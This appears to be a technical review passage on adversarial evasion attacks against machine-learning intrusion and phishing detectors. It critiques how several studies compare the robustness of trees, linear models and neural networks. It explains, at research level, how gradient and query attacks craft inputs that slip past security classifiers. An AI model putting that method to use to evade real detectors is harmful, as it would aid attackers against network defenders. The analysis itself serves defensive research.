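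Papernot and colleagues attacked three of the models with FGSM, using ε = 0.25. Two of these, the network and logistic regression, already have gradients. To smooth the output of the third, a nearest-neighbour classifier, they replaced the single closest training image with an average over all the training images, weighted by closeness. For the support vector machine, they moved each image perpendicular to the decision boundary of its class.

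Attacking the decision tree required a new algorithm, which starts at the leaf that the image reaches, goes up to the parent split and searches the other branch for a leaf with a different class. If there is none, it goes up another level. Once it finds one, it changes the features tested on the path to that leaf so that the image reaches it. Suppose the last split before a leaf labelled "7" tests whether a certain pixel is below 0.2, and the leaf on the other side is labelled "1". If the pixel is 0, raising it to 0.2 changes the predicted class from "7" to "1". Papernot and colleagues believed this was the first attack algorithm for decision trees, although Kantchelian and colleagues had posted their exact search eight months earlier. The new method is fast but does not search for the smallest change. It also handles only one tree, and in a forest, changing one tree's vote will rarely change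 the result.

The decision tree was the most vulnerable model. It misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model had produced them, while the neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Logistic regression produced effective adversarial examples, of which the tree misclassified 87.42% and the support vector machine 91.43%. Voting gave limited protection, since the ensemble still misclassified 44.14% of them.

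The perturbations behind these rates differed in size. Papernot and colleagues adjusted the other attacks until the average perturbation, measured in ℓ1, was 11.5%. They could not adjust the tree attack, whose perturbations averaged only 1.05%, so its examples were at a disadvantage against every other model. The study also did not compare the transfer rates with error rates under random perturbations of the same size.

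The tree's result is still informative. If altered images within the budget fool a model 87% of the time, its true robust accuracy is at most 13%, wherever the images came from. The network's result is much less informative, because an attacker using the network's own gradients would have had a more direct way to fool it.

### When the surrogate is a poor match

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says that an attacker who trains a surrogate independently relies partly on luck, and that the attack is more likely to succeed if the surrogate is trained to imitate the target. Papernot and colleagues used the target to label 100 images, then trained a surrogate on those labels. They created a new image from each existing one by moving it a small step in the direction to which the surrogate's output was most sensitive, used the target to label the new images, and trained the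 surrogate again. Each round doubled the number of images, so three rounds took 800 queries in total.

An attack using a logistic regression surrogate built this way and FGSM at ε = 0.3 fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, so the surrogate and target were unusually well matched. Google had not disclosed what kind of model it used.

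Imitating the decision tree was much harder. The best neural-network surrogate agreed with a target neural network on 89.28% of test images, but no neural-network surrogate agreed with the tree on more than 62.75%. Logistic regression surrogates reached at most 41.93%. Papernot and colleagues suggest this may be because the tree has no gradient. Another possible reason is that small steps often carried the images across the tree's thresholds, so the surrogate learned from erratic labels.

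Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) tested support vector machines and neural networks on adversarial examples made on each kind of model, and on random perturbations. Examples made on networks fooled the support vector machines far more often than random perturbations did, but examples made on support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often. Without this comparison, a reader could have mistaken ordinary sensitivity to noise for transfer.

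Attackers can use several surrogates instead of relying on one. Goodfellow reproduces results in which images made to fool four image-recognition networks left a fifth network with between 0% and 6% accuracy. But all five were neural networks, so the experiment does not show whether a collection of networks would be a good surrogate for a random forest.

### The traffic data and the models

Raj and colleagues used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.23 million network flows, each a summary of one exchange between devices. The flows belong to 12 classes, one for benign traffic and 11 for different kinds of attack. The classes are very uneven in size. Of the 246,283 flows in the test set, 88,270 are port scans, 66,299 are benign, and only one is ARP spoofing. The researchers duplicated flows from the smaller classes in the training data and gave rare classes more weight, but left the test set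 as it was.

Each flow has 30 features, including its duration, packet counts, packet sizes, identifier, source and destination ports, and the time it took place. Raj and colleagues rescaled the features to a standard deviation of one, so ε = 0.01 allows each feature to change by a hundredth of its standard deviation. They describe this as 1% of the normalised range, but features rescaled this way have no fixed range.

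The two neural networks are more alike than their names suggest. The "CNN" has six fully connected layers of 256 units and, according to the paper's formula, no convolutions. The LSTM, a type of network designed for sequences, received all 30 features as a single time step. The number of trees in the forest, either 100 or 200, was chosen by cross-validation. PGD started at the original input and took 40 steps of ε/4, enough to reach the edge of the budget at every ε.

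| Attack | ε | CNN, own gradients | LSTM, own gradients | Forest, CNN's gradients | Forest's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% | 1.000 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% | 0.116 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% | 0.112 |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% | 0.112 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% | 0.118 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% | 0.112 |
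| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% | 0.139 |

### Comparison with a constant prediction

The forest's accuracy barely changes between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, and it is close to that of a classifier that labels every flow benign. Such a classifier would be right on 66,299 of the 246,283 test flows, or 26.9%.

The F1 scores also fit a constant classifier that labels every flow benign. Precision is the share of flows given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of a class's flows that receive its label. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. On benign traffic, the constant classifier has a precision of 0.269 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.424. Its F1 on every other class is 0. Weighting the classes by size, as the paper does, gives an overall F1 of 0.269 × 0.424 = 0.114. The forest's scores are between 0.112 and 0.118 in five of the six attack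 settings.

The paper's description does not fit well with the simplest explanation, that the forest labelled almost everything benign. The paper reports that at ε = 0.01 every category except brute-force attacks fell below an F1 of 0.4, and that benign classification "essentially failed completely". A forest that labelled everything benign would correctly label all the benign traffic and have an F1 of 0.42 on that class. Other combinations of errors could also produce similar averages, so settling the matter would require the forest's confusion matrix, which counts how often it gave each label to each class.

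At ε = 0.1, PGD left all three models with accuracies between 28.0% and 29.6%, lower than the 35.8% that a classifier would score by always answering "port scan". No perturbation can change that classifier's answer, so it would have the highest robust accuracy of the four while being useless as a detector. The networks still predicted more than one class, since their F1 scores were 0.286 and 0.250.

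### Would random noise have done the same?

At ε = 0.01, the CNN that Raj and colleagues used to make the FGSM inputs still classified 95.5% of the altered flows correctly, while the forest classified only 26.8% correctly. At least 68.7% of the flows therefore fooled the forest but not the CNN. Papernot and colleagues counted transfer only among examples that fooled the source model, which would exclude most of these flows. The forest's errors therefore cannot come mainly from weaknesses it shares with the CNN.

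The features may explain the failure. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, an ε of 0.01 would move a flow by about 14 minutes. When each kind of attack occurs in its own time window, a forest can learn to recognise the window, and a 14-minute shift may put a flow in the wrong one. Rates such as bytes per second can cause a similar problem, because a few floods with enormous values can make the standard deviation so large that most ordinary flows differ by less than a hundredth of it. A change of 0.01 can then cross many thresholds at once. In either case, almost any change of that size could mislead the forest, even one not guided by a gradient.

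A test with random noise could check this. Raj and colleagues describe adding Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but they report no figures, only that the CNN seemed to cope best with this and another change in the data. A closer control for FGSM would move every feature by exactly ε, up or down at random. If the forest again scored about 27%, the CNN's gradients would have contributed almost nothing to the forest's low score under FGSM.

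Such a result would not make the forest more robust, since a random perturbation within the budget counts as much as a chosen one. It would change the explanation for the failure, and therefore the remedy. Removing the timestamp and identifier, or rescaling the rates, might help a forest that fails under random noise.

The researchers could also have run the transfer procedure with ε = 0, where the forest should have scored 99.98% again. If the forest had received features on a different scale than in training, it could have given nearly the same answer at every budget, much as the table shows. Nothing in the paper indicates such an error, but the published results do not rule it out.

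Raj and colleagues instead blame the forest's threshold-based splits, in contrast to the smooth boundaries of neural networks. Thresholds are probably part of the cause but cannot be all of it, since a later comparison on other intrusion data found tree ensembles robust. The paper also reports what it calls a CLEVER score, which its formula defines as the average distance between flows of the same class. The formula does not include the classifier, so the score cannot differ between a forest and a network and does not help explain the forest's failure.

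### How firm the ranking is

The transfer attack's weakness as a test matters little here because the attack succeeded so often. If the reported figures are correct, the forest's attack gap at ε = 0.01 is at most 26.8 points. If the forest had kept 95% accuracy instead, that might have been only because the surrogate was a poor match for it.

The remaining uncertainty is therefore about the networks. At ε = 0.01, the CNN kept 85.4% accuracy under PGD, so the forest could be more robust only if the CNN's true accuracy under attack were more than 58.6 points lower. That is unlikely, since PGD ran for 40 steps with the network's own gradients, even without random restarts. The margin shrinks to 18.7 points at ε = 0.05.

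At ε = 0.1, the results no longer show whether the forest or the CNN is more robust. The forest scored 28.0% under PGD, slightly more than its 26.6% at ε = 0.05. True robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because every perturbation allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.1, so the forest's true value at 0.1 is at most 26.6%. The CNN's measured 28.7% is about two points higher, and a somewhat better attack on the CNN could remove that difference.

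All of these figures come from tests on rows in a table of features. An attacker on a real network cannot freely alter a flow's protocol number or timestamp, and must keep the packet statistics consistent. Raj and colleagues argue that changes of up to 0.1 are small enough for an attacker to make, but they acknowledge in their limitations section that FGSM and PGD inputs "will still result in broken network packet samples". Such tests are not enough to support the recommendation to deploy CNNs.

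The comparison would have been more reliable if the study had tested two kinds of attacker separately instead of mixing them. To represent an attacker who cannot see the detector, the researchers could have trained a fourth model as a surrogate, generated adversarial examples against it, and tested all three detectors on them. To represent an attacker with full access, they could have kept PGD for the networks and used a label-only attack or an exact search on the forest.

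## Identical gradient attacks on shallow and deep models in security data

Comparing only differentiable models avoids the difficulty of attacking trees, but the same gradient attack can still be a harder test for one model than for another. FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation for a linear model such as logistic regression, but can miss it for a deep network. In two studies of intrusion detectors, simpler models appeared more robust than deep ones under identical gradient attacks. *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) compared logistic regression with deep networks and trees, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) compared networks with one to five hidden layers.

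### FGSM on linear and nonlinear scores

A linear model computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and chooses the class by its sign. A perturbation δ changes the score by $\sum_j w_j\delta_j$. If no feature may move by more than ε, the largest possible change is $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, or $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The prediction can change only if this is enough to bring the score to zero, so the minimal adversarial distance in ℓ∞ is

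$$r^*_\infty(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

For $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$ and $x = (0.3, 0.2)$, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and $\|w\|_1$ is 3, so the $L_\infty$ distance to the decision boundary is 0.4/3, or about 0.133. An FGSM step of that size lowers the first feature to 0.167 and raises the second to 0.333, which makes the score zero. Any larger step changes the class. With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the score only to 0.1 and fails. No other perturbation within that budget could lower the score further, so the failure proves that the input is robust at this ε.

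In a deep network, the slope at $x$ may change within the budget. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Such a network could compute the score $0.3 + 0.5x - 2\max(0,\, x - 0.05)$ from a single feature. At $x = 0$ the score is 0.3 and the slope is positive, so FGSM lowers $x$. With ε = 0.3, $x$ becomes −0.3 and the score is still 0.15. Raising $x$ to +0.3 would have lowered the score to −0.05 and changed the class.

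If a linear model looks more robust than a deep network under FGSM, it is more robust at the perturbation budget tested, but a deep network may look more robust only because FGSM missed its adversarial examples.

### Logistic regression in CARE

CARE is a platform for testing security classifiers. Its most detailed results come from CICIDS2017, a dataset of network flows with 80 features each. Zhang, Liu and Dong sampled 11,632 benign and 7,744 malicious flows from it. An attack succeeds if the detector labels an altered malicious flow benign. Logistic regression and the multilayer perceptron, a fully connected network, both have a recall of 0.98, so they label about 2% of unaltered malicious flows benign.

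The researchers limited FGSM, PGD and the score-based attacks to a budget of 0.05 in ℓ∞. They limited attacks that tend to change only a few features to 1 in ℓ1, the sum of all the changes. The second group includes the gradient attacks JSMA, which picks the most influential features, and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards a linear estimate of the decision boundary. It also includes the label-only attacks Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump.

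| Model | FGSM and PGD (ℓ∞) | Best score-based attack (ℓ∞) | JSMA (ℓ1) | DeepFool (ℓ1) | Boundary Attack (ℓ1) | HopSkipJump (ℓ1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.20% | 5.94% | 98.44% | 98.44% | 4.39% | 39.79% |
| Support vector machine | 97.93% | 2.58% | 98.44% | 98.44% | 6.46% | 99.74% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 99.48% | 85.97% | 98.71% | 97.24% | 65.12% | 76.56% |
| Decision tree | – | 99.74% | – | – | 99.74% | 99.74% |
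| Random forest | – | 37.72% | – | – | 97.93% | 97.93% |
| XGBoost | – | 79.84% | – | – | 87.86% | 97.67% |

The ℓ∞ attacks fooled logistic regression on at most 6.20% of flows, while FGSM fooled the perceptron on 99.48%. If FGSM worked on logistic regression as the formula predicts, 6.20% is the maximum for any attack within the same limit. The perceptron's maximum is at least 99.48%, so logistic regression is far more robust at this limit. Two other gradient attacks with the same limit also reached exactly 6.20%, and no score-based attack exceeded it, which is consistent with 6.20% being the maximum.

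FGSM and PGD also succeeded more than 90% of the time on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer. However, 22 of the 36 success rates for these three models either equal the perceptron's or differ from them by a whole number of percentage points. Separate experiments would rarely produce such a pattern, so the perceptron is the safer comparison.

### What could overturn the ranking

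One possible problem is a saturated loss. When logistic regression is very confident, its loss is almost flat. In 32-bit floating point, a probability can round to exactly 1 once the score exceeds about 17. A program that calculates the gradient from the difference between the probability and the label then gets zero, and FGSM does not change the input. If this happened, the attack would fool only flows with less extreme scores, and the 6.20% figure would be too low.

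The support vector machine's result gives some reason to suspect this. The paper does not specify whether the model was linear. If it was, it probably learned a boundary similar to that of logistic regression, yet FGSM fooled it on 97.93% of flows. The researchers could have checked without running an attack, by computing $|w \cdot x + b|/\|w\|_1$ for every flow and counting how many values fell below 0.05.

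FGSM can still find a minimal-distance adversarial point when feature values are limited. Suppose the first feature in the earlier example cannot fall below 0.25. It can then lower the score by only 0.1, so the second feature must rise by 0.3 and the minimal distance becomes 0.3. FGSM with ε = 0.3, clipped to the permitted range, finds that point. FGSM also still works when a feature is fixed, since the attack only has to leave that feature's weight out of the sum.

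Some traffic features depend on others, and CARE describes a procedure that recalculates some features after an attack has changed others. Suppose a linear model uses two features, and the second must always move three times as far as the first. FGSM lowers the first feature by 0.1, which would lower the score by 0.2 on its own. But the second feature then falls by 0.3, and the score rises by 0.1 overall. The attack moves the score in the wrong direction because it ignores the dependency, even though the model is linear.

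The choice of norm clearly affects the CARE results. JSMA and DeepFool fooled logistic regression on 98.44% of flows, about as often as they fooled the perceptron. The smallest ℓ1 change that reaches the decision boundary alters only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the minimal distance is $|w \cdot x + b|/\max_j|w_j|$. In the example, this distance is 0.4/2 = 0.2, so the attacker lowers the first feature from 0.3 to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged.

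An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 can change a linear score by up to $0.05\|w\|_1$, while one with an ℓ1 budget of 1 can change it by up to the largest absolute weight. With 80 equal weights, the ℓ∞ budget allows a change four times as large. If a few weights dominate, the ℓ1 budget allows the larger change. Logistic regression could therefore be robust in ℓ∞ and fragile in ℓ1 even if the attacks work correctly. Zhang, Liu and Dong call it "the most robust model", but their results support this only for the ℓ∞ budget.

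### When the linear model appears weaker

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order in *TabAttackBench*, a benchmark on other tabular data. They tested logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron and two transformers on 11 datasets, eight of which had only numerical features. On those eight, logistic regression was consistently the most vulnerable. They suggest its linear boundary may be easier to exploit.

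This order is harder to establish because the deep networks appeared more robust, and FGSM may have missed more of their adversarial examples. He and colleagues also ran PGD, but with ten steps of ε/10 from a random starting point. These steps move each feature by at most ε in total, so a feature that starts on the wrong side of its original value cannot reach the opposite edge of the budget. On a linear model with uniformly random starts, this PGD changes the score on average by only three quarters as much as FGSM does.

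On the benchmark's breast-cancer data, attacks on one transformer sometimes succeeded less often at larger budgets. The true share of vulnerable inputs cannot fall as the budget grows, so the attacks must have missed some adversarial examples. The researchers mention gradient masking as a possible cause. The models also differed in accuracy before any attack. On one housing dataset, logistic regression classified 70.3% of unaltered inputs correctly and the perceptron 85.8%. Because the benchmark counts every wrong prediction as a successful attack, logistic regression's attack success rate started about 15 points higher than the perceptron's.

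Goodfellow and colleagues had reported a similar ranking on handwritten digits. FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave a shallow softmax classifier, the multi-class form of logistic regression, an error rate of 99.9%, compared with 89.4% for a deeper network. These figures are only lower bounds on the worst-case error rates at this ε, so the network's could be anywhere from 89.4% to 100%, and a stronger attack might have removed the difference.

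### Success rates and the size of the perturbation

Gradient attacks did not run on CARE's three tree models, but HopSkipJump fooled each of them on more than 97% of flows. Zhang, Liu and Dong conclude that trees are "even more vulnerable than deep models". On the perceptron, HopSkipJump succeeded only 76.56% of the time, but JSMA reached 98.71% with the same ℓ1 limit. The perceptron therefore appears more robust than the trees only because HopSkipJump is a weaker attack on it. When each of the nine single models is judged by the most successful ℓ1 attack on it, success rates range from 96.7% to 99.7%, which is too narrow a range to rank the models.

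The perturbation budget helps explain why the rates are so similar. HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack start from an input that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original. Without a budget they would succeed on every flow, so a success rate is only informative when reported with the budget.

CARE's ℓ1 perturbation limit of 1 is hard to interpret because the paper does not say how the features were scaled. If they ran from 0 to 1, the attacker could move one feature across its entire range and past every threshold on it, so a high success rate against a tree would be unsurprising. If they had a standard deviation of one, the attacker could change one feature by one standard deviation, or each of the 80 features by 1/80 of a standard deviation.

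Measuring success at many budgets gives more information, because which of two models is more robust can depend on the budget. Suppose that model A's minimal adversarial distances on four inputs are all 0.03, and model B's are 0.01, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.2. At a budget of ε = 0.02, an ideal attack fools A on none of the inputs and B on half. At 0.05 it fools A on all of them and B still on half, and at 0.3 it fools both models on all four.

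Zhang, Liu and Dong varied the budget for some models. Attack success rose gradually against the deep networks but jumped at a budget of 0.005 against the trees. The main ℓ∞ comparison used a budget ten times as large. A comparison near 0.005 might have separated the models better, although the researchers acknowledge that no single norm captures how hard different traffic features are to change.

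The ℓ∞ results allow one ranking that involves trees. If the 6.20% figure for logistic regression is exact, that model is more robust at this budget than both the random forest and XGBoost. Score-based attacks fooled the random forest on 37.72% of flows and XGBoost on 79.84%, and the strongest possible attack would fool each model at least that often.

### Networks with one to five hidden layers

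elShehaby and Matrawy first studied depth in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025). They trained five networks on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another dataset of network traffic, and five on the MNIST digits, and attacked them all with FGSM. On the traffic data, the main result is recall on malicious flows.

| Hidden layers | Units in each layer | Adjustable parameters (traffic model) | Traffic recall, ε = 0.06 | Traffic recall, ε = 0.08 | Traffic recall, ε = 0.1 | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
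|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 5,121 | 0.998 | 0.933 | 0.700 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 64, 128 | 13,505 | 0.978 | 0.885 | 0.533 | 0.425 |
| 3 | 64, 128, 128 | 30,017 | 0.956 | 0.431 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 64, 128, 512, 128 | 145,217 | 0.954 | 0.539 | 0.325 | 0.501 |
| 5 | 64, 128, 512, 128, 64 | 153,409 | 0.592 | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.451 |

All five traffic models detected at least 99.9% of unaltered malicious flows. At ε = 0.1, the one-layer network detected 70%, while the five-layer network detected none. The five-layer network's accuracy was still 80% because it labelled every flow benign, and about 80% of the flows were benign.

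The five-layer network's recall is already zero at this budget, so the one-layer network cannot be less robust. But 0.700 is only an upper bound on the one-layer network's recall under the strongest possible attack, so the size of its advantage is unknown. At ε = 0.08, the order would reverse only if a stronger attack than FGSM lowered the one-layer network's recall by more than 68 additional points.

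On MNIST, the one-layer network did worst, which elShehaby and Matrawy attribute to the larger number of inputs (784 pixels compared with 78 traffic features). A larger attack gap could also explain why the deeper networks appeared more robust on MNIST. On traffic data, it is unclear whether depth itself caused the difference, because the five-layer network has about 30 times as many parameters as the one-layer network.

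### Did a different attack confirm the advantage?

The 2026 study covers about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of the same traffic dataset. elShehaby and Matrawy varied the number of features from 12 to 123, the activation function and the use of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They removed flow identifiers and timestamps, which may have misled the random forest in the study by Raj and colleagues. Besides FGSM, they used PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD started at the original input. They counted an attack as successful only when it turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one.

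On average, all three attacks succeeded more often against deeper networks, and PGD and BIM generally succeeded more often than FGSM. ReLU networks were more robust than networks with two smoother activation functions, and dropout made little difference. Using fewer features usually made networks more robust, but at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, networks with 12 features were easier to fool than those with 30. The charts' 95% confidence intervals combine different depths, budgets and feature counts, so they do not show how much the result for one design would vary if the network were retrained.

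The paper did not confirm the advantage of shallow networks with a gradient-free attack or tuned step sizes. It reports no step sizes or iteration counts for PGD and BIM, and all three attacks follow the same gradient, so they can fail for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues warn that even the best existing attacks are insufficient with default settings. Gradient attacks generally find the optimal path across a decision boundary only in linear models, though elShehaby and Matrawy describe them as calculating the "exact, mathematically optimal path".

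Another attack is most needed for ReLU, because elShehaby and Matrawy attribute its advantage to gradient masking. They also argue that real attackers rarely have access to a detector's gradients and that simple changes made without gradients are more practical. Robustness that depends on misleading gradients would not protect a detector against such changes.

### What the confidence results add

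The study also measured how much each attack lowered the probability a network gave the correct class. The median drop was large for the one-layer network and very small for the five-layer network. Since attacks succeeded more often on the five-layer network, elShehaby and Matrawy conclude that it makes confident errors.

The small drop in confidence does not fit the paper's definition. A misclassified flow has a probability of at most 50% for its correct class, so if the network began at 99%, the drop is at least 49 points. An attack that fools 60% of such flows therefore lowers the average by at least 29 points. The charts may instead show confidence in whichever class the network predicts. A flow that goes from 99% malicious to 99% benign would then show no drop, which would agree with the researchers' conclusion, but the paper does not define the measure this way.

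The large drop in the one-layer network's confidence suggests that its gradients were at least partly useful to the attacks. It may also mean that many inputs ended close to the decision boundary. In the linear example, FGSM with ε = 0.1 cuts the score from 0.4 to 0.1 without changing the class, but a budget only 0.034 larger would change it. A slightly larger budget, or a better attack at the same budget, might therefore fool the shallow network much more often.

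### The comparison with adversarial training

elShehaby and Matrawy finally compared a one-layer ReLU network, trained normally on 30 features, with four- and five-layer networks trained on adversarial examples using all 123 features. At ε = 0.5, attacks fooled the shallow network less than 30% of the time and the deep ReLU networks more than 50% of the time. They conclude that the simple design offers better resistance than adversarial training.

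The models in this comparison differ in number of features and training method as well as depth. The number of features matters because ε limits each feature separately. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that, for a linear score with weights of a given average size, the largest possible change is proportional to the number of features. An attacker with 123 features could therefore change the score about four times as much as one with 30. Some of the shallow network's advantage may come from having fewer features to attack.

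Training every depth on the same 30 features, with and without adversarial training, would separate these effects. The shallow network also needs a stronger test, because its advantage depends on how many adversarial examples the attacks missed. It has 64 ReLUs, each either on or off, so it may be small enough for the kind of exact search that Kantchelian and colleagues used on trees. If that is too slow, a label-only attack and PGD with several step sizes and random restarts could still show whether the 30% figure was too low.

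## Phishing and intrusion data: three query attacks on trees that disagree

Query attacks need only a model's outputs, so they can run on trees, but the same tree ensemble can look robust under one and fragile under another. Rajhans and Khawarey attacked random forests and XGBoost with three query attacks, ZOO, HopSkipJump and Square Attack, and attacked a small neural network with FGSM and PGD. On phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy, averaged over a range of budgets, was 0.980 under ZOO, 0.653 under HopSkipJump and 0.362 under Square Attack. The network averaged 0.610 under FGSM. XGBoost would therefore rank far above the network in a study that used only ZOO on the trees, but far below it in one that used only Square Attack.

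### The data, the models and the Robustness Index

The phishing dataset has 48 features for each of 10,000 web addresses, half of them malicious. The other three datasets contain network traffic: UNSW-NB15 with 43 features, NF-ToN-IoT with 10, and HIKARI-2021, which covers encrypted connections, with 83. Rajhans and Khawarey rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of one, so their largest budget, 0.30 in ℓ∞, lets an attack change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

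On the phishing data and UNSW-NB15, the forest has 200 trees of depth up to 12, and XGBoost has 200 trees of depth up to 6. The network has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 ReLUs. The researchers did not test it on the other two datasets because, they write, gradient attacks on the larger test sets would have taken too long without a graphics processor. This reason is puzzling because they sampled only 40,000 flows from NF-ToN-IoT and 20,000 from HIKARI-2021, yet attacked the network on UNSW-NB15, which has 82,332 records.

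They summarise each attack by a Robustness Index, or RI, which is accuracy averaged over all budgets from 0 to 0.30:

$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{0.30}\int_0^{0.30} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

In practice they measured accuracy at ten evenly spaced budgets and joined the points with straight lines. A higher RI means that the model kept more accuracy under that attack. But RI is an average, so it does not show at which budgets the model lost accuracy. For example, the forest on UNSW-NB15 has an RI of 0.184 under Square Attack, even though its accuracy is near zero at every budget above 0.167.

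The RI is the average true robust accuracy plus the average attack gap, so the difference between two attacks' RIs on the same model and inputs is a lower limit on how much the weaker attack missed. If the RIs are 0.980 and 0.362, the true average is at most 0.362, so the weaker attack has an average gap of at least 0.618.

### How the three attacks use their queries

**ZOO** estimates a gradient from the model's output scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) designed it for neural networks but expected it to work in principle on any classifier that returns scores. Their version picks a feature at random, evaluates the loss at 0.0001 above and below its current value, and divides the difference by the distance between the two points. It then moves the feature according to the estimated slope and picks another. The step is small because a shorter step gives a more accurate slope on a smooth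 function.

Rajhans and Khawarey used a simpler version that compares the loss at the current input with the loss after a small increase in one feature:

$$\hat g_j = \frac{L(x + h e_j, y) - L(x,y)}{h}.$$

Here $e_j$ stands for a change in feature $j$ alone, and $h$ is the size of that change. The attack then moves each feature in the direction of its slope's sign. With $d$ features, one round needs $d+1$ queries, one for the current input and one per feature, and the researchers ran 20 rounds at each budget. Because this version tests only increases, it misses a threshold just below a feature's current value, which the original version would detect.

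**Square Attack** (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also uses the output scores but does not estimate a slope. It starts with an image in which every colour value has moved up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the change inside it to plus or minus ε at random, and queries the model. If the scores have moved towards an error, it keeps the new square; otherwise it restores the old one. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Each trial takes one query, and the attack stops at the first error.

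The squares suit networks that process neighbouring pixels together. Traffic features have no spatial layout, and Rajhans and Khawarey do not explain how they adapted the squares. The size of the attack's moves probably matters most for trees, since every trial uses nearly the whole perturbation budget.

**HopSkipJump** needs only the predicted class. It starts from any misclassified point and uses binary search between that point and the original input to find a point just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. From there it takes small steps in random directions and records which ones stay on the wrong side. It averages the directions, weighted by these results, to estimate the direction that leads away from the boundary. The attack steps that way, halving the step if the prediction becomes correct again, then returns to the boundary with another binary search between the new point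 and the original. It repeats this cycle to bring the adversarial example closer to the original. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) prove in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that an idealised version converges, but the proof assumes a smooth boundary, and a tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at right angles.

A small example shows why the size of the moves matters. Suppose a model adds up three trees, each of which tests a different feature and outputs +1 if that feature rises by more than 0.2 and −1 otherwise. The total for the original input is −3, and the class changes when the total is above zero, so at least two features have to rise. ZOO with $h = 0.0001$ moves each feature too little to change the total, so all three estimated slopes are zero. Square Attack with ε = 0.3 might begin by raising the first feature and lowering the others, which gives a total of −1. If it then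 raises the second feature too, the total becomes +1 and the attack succeeds. Of the eight ways to move all three features up or down by 0.3, four change the class.

Large moves can also miss adversarial examples. If a tree output +1 only when a feature rose by between 0.1 and 0.2, an attack that moved every feature by exactly 0.3 would skip that interval. Square Attack's results, like those of ZOO and HopSkipJump, are therefore upper bounds on the trees' true robustness.

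### Results on the four datasets

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, HopSkipJump | RI, Square Attack | RI, FGSM | RI, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Neural network | 0.857 | – | – | – | 0.610 | 0.725 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 | – | – |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 | – | – |
| UNSW-NB15 | Neural network | 0.774 | – | – | – | 0.692 | 0.733 |
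| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 | – | – |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 | – | – |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 | – | – |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 | – | – |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 | – | – |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 | – | – |

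The choice of attack also changes which of the two tree ensembles looks more robust. XGBoost looks more robust than the forest on all four datasets under ZOO, but less robust on three of them under Square Attack.

On the phishing data, the strongest attack on XGBoost gave it an average 0.248 below the network's. XGBoost's true average is at most 0.362, so the network is more robust unless FGSM overestimated the network's average by at least 0.248, which would be a large error for a small ReLU network. In a separate experiment on UNSW-NB15, the best PGD setting lowered the network's RI by only 0.039 compared with FGSM. The network is therefore likely to be more robust than XGBoost on the phishing data, but the study doesn't prove this because it gives no lower bound on the network's average.

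The scores under HopSkipJump are too close to rank the models. Rajhans and Khawarey used only 120 test inputs for this attack, compared with 300 for ZOO and Square Attack and the full test set for the network. With 120 inputs, XGBoost's score of 0.653 has a 95% margin of error of up to about 0.085, twice its difference from the network's 0.610. The network's score is also uncertain. The step-size experiment lists it as 0.677 under FGSM, which would put the network ahead of XGBoost. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the difference between the network's two scores to using a 300-input sample in the main results, but elsewhere they write that FGSM and PGD ran on the full test set.

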